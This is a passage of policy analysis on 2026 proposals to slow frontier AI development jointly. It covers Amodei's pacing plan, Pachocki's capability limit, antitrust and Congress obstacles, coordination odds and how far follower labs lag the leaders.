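A rule or agreement needs more than one test to decide which developers it covers. A spending test works best for permanent duties such as audits, because a company knows in advance whether it qualifies. A capability test is also needed, to cover small developers with dangerous models. A compute test still gives early warning that a large model is coming, and the EU uses it this way in its two-week notification rule.

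### Proposals to slow down together

Support for a joint slowdown grew quickly in 2026. In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development (The Irish Times, 2026). The company added that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced labs to agree, as well as rules on what would start or end it and who would oversee it.

On 28 July, 1,224 employees of frontier labs published a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. According to an early count reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Meta's chief scientist signed,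 but SpaceX was absent.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps in September. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei believed that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety research.

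Altman supported the Anthropic CEO's three-step plan for slowing the AI industry. Musk also endorsed it, but said research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from release, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would lengthen the delay before the public learns what the labs can do, without slowing the labs.

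Amodei published more detailed proposals for legislation on 30 November, including a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. If a lab produces a new generation every six months and can't start the next until the wait is over, each generation would take eight or nine months, which cuts the pace by 25% to 33%. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working with the older model during the wait.

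OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed that developers commit not to go beyond a certain log-perplexity score, combined with other measurements, until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The milestone could be a successor to today's practice of monitoring models' written reasoning. After reaching it, developers would agree on the next limit.

Such a limit would have to come soon to precede the new abilities Pachocki expects at scores of 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's scores have been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. At that rate, a lab at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in about five months. The other measurements are essential because log-perplexity doesn't reflect gains from later training.

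### Objections to these proposals

Some critics think the proposals are too weak. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

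Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the proposal to slow the race came from Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which is winning the race and was preparing to sell shares at the time. A common speed limit could protect the company's lead. This is a good reason not to let companies write the limit, but the endorsements from Altman and Musk suggest that rivals don't see the plan as merely a way to hold them back. Amodei, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also says that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. Mowshowitz agrees with most of the principles but doubts that they can be enforced. Companies could write risk reports that satisfy the law but reveal little, and the labs have not given evaluators full employee-like access.

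Competitors that agree to limit their output may also break antitrust law. Amodei wants a waiver, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026). President Trump opposes both pacing and binding rules, so Congress might have to override his veto to pass a binding law. An override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, according to *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (Wiblin). Democrats will have at least 56 senators and 250 representatives, so even if they all voted together, they would need up to 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives.

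### Why fewer leaders make agreement easier

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs to players in a prisoner's dilemma. All of them may prefer a general slowdown to a race, but each does better by continuing, whether or not the others slow down. They therefore race unless they have a binding agreement.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to hold back potentially dangerous models and said it would no longer hold back such models if rivals were close to matching them, Dawn reported. The number of capable rivals therefore affects which promises companies are willing to make, as well as whether they keep them.

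Suppose each member of an agreement has a 90% chance of keeping to it for a year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do is 73% for three members, 48% for seven and 28% for twelve. Three labs probably had enough chips for a training run of 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026, while seven to twelve organisations had enough for 10^26 at the end of 2025. On these assumptions, an agreement limited to runs of 10^27 FLOP is at least one and a half times as likely to hold for a year as one that covers every organisation able to train at 10^26. In reality the chances aren't independent, because if one company cheats, the others have a reason to follow.

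A lab also gains more by cheating when detection takes longer. If it secretly continued development for 2.3 months, the recent median disclosure lag, it would gain about 2.7 ECI points at the usual rate of 14 points a year. With a seven-month lag, it would gain over 8 points, roughly the gap between closed and open-weight models. Embedded evaluators could detect cheating considerably sooner, and placing them in three companies is cheaper than placing them in twelve.

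### How long the leaders can hold back alone

An agreement among the leaders does not stop the followers. Suppose the followers are 8 points behind and gain 14 points a year, as the leaders did before the agreement. The table shows what happens if only the leaders slow down.

| Leaders' new pace | Followers draw level after | Delay to the frontier by then |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 6.9 months | 6.9 months |
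| Half speed | 13.7 months | 6.9 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 27.4 months | 6.9 months |

The delay is 6.9 months in every row because once the followers catch up, they set the frontier themselves and reach each new level that much later than the leaders would have. A gentler slowdown lasts longer but doesn't increase the total delay. Counting from the leaders' private models adds about two months, so restraint by the leaders alone could delay the frontier by roughly seven to nine months, less than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

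To delay the frontier by a given number of months, an agreement must include, or slow by other means, every developer less than that far behind. One leading lab acting alone would delay it very little, since Google passed GPT-5's score 103 days after GPT-5's release. For a year's delay, the agreement would have to include or slow Moonshot, whose best model was 93 days behind in December 2026, and Amazon, which was 177 days behind. It would probably have to do the same for Z.ai, which took eight months to match GPT-5.

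Amodei's conditions on China serve this purpose. He wants to restrict exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protect models better against theft and prevent unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. If followers gained only 7 points a year without the leaders' models to copy, the leaders could stop for almost 14 months before anyone drew level, or continue at half speed and never be caught.

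A long slowdown requires secure model weights. A thief can't get ahead by copying alone, but could use a stolen model to build the next one while its owner waited. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China's government is stealing weights from US companies.

The argument about China can also be an excuse. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the industry has used talk of a race to lobby for less regulation, among other things. The measured lag undercuts the crudest version of that talk, because a three-month US slowdown wouldn't by itself let a follower that is seven months behind take the lead.

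### Whether the spread of AI makes limits futile

Suppose every major government, including China's, agreed to prohibit models better than today's best. Renting the chips for a 10^26 FLOP training run now costs about $140 million. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, then in two years an equally capable model would cost about $4 million to train, even at today's chip prices, and would need about 900 H100-equivalents for 90 days. A small company could afford to train a model slightly better than today's best, and inspectors would have little chance of finding it. If the company published the weights, nobody could recall them. The careful developers would then have given up their lead and delayed the danger only briefly. The first part of this is already happening, as open-weight models match the closed ones of about six months earlier.

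This argument is right about any fixed level of capability. No plausible limit can keep today's best abilities rare for many years, so governments have to prepare for their spread whether or not anyone slows AI development.

It is much weaker against an agreement to slow the frontier, because the compute followers need falls partly as a result of what the leaders do. Finding better methods takes experiments that use a lot of compute, and followers also learn from the leaders' results and outputs. If the few companies with the most research compute slowed down, methods would probably improve more slowly everywhere, and 900 chips would not be enough two years later. Improvement wouldn't stop, because Chinese developers also find and publish their own efficient methods. Nobody has measured how much of the improvement depends on the leaders.

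Extending the frontier also takes far more chips than matching an old model, which gives governments some leverage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making access to the latest chips conditional on joining a shared oversight scheme. This would do little to stop a small company from reproducing a two-year-old model, but a developer trying to overtake OpenAI would struggle without those chips.

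A delay of seven to nine months can be useful even if everything spreads afterwards, because it gives defenders time to fix flaws like those Project Glasswing found. The delay is less useful if companies use the time to prepare their next big advance, which is why Pachocki's proposal ties the limit to a safety milestone.

Some proposals would shorten the delay. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving labs antitrust protection only if they regularly release capable open-weight models that have passed independent risk evaluations. These releases would increase competition and give users an alternative to Chinese models, but they would also help trailing developers catch up. A government that wanted to use the antitrust protection to support a slowdown would therefore have to keep the released models well behind the frontier.
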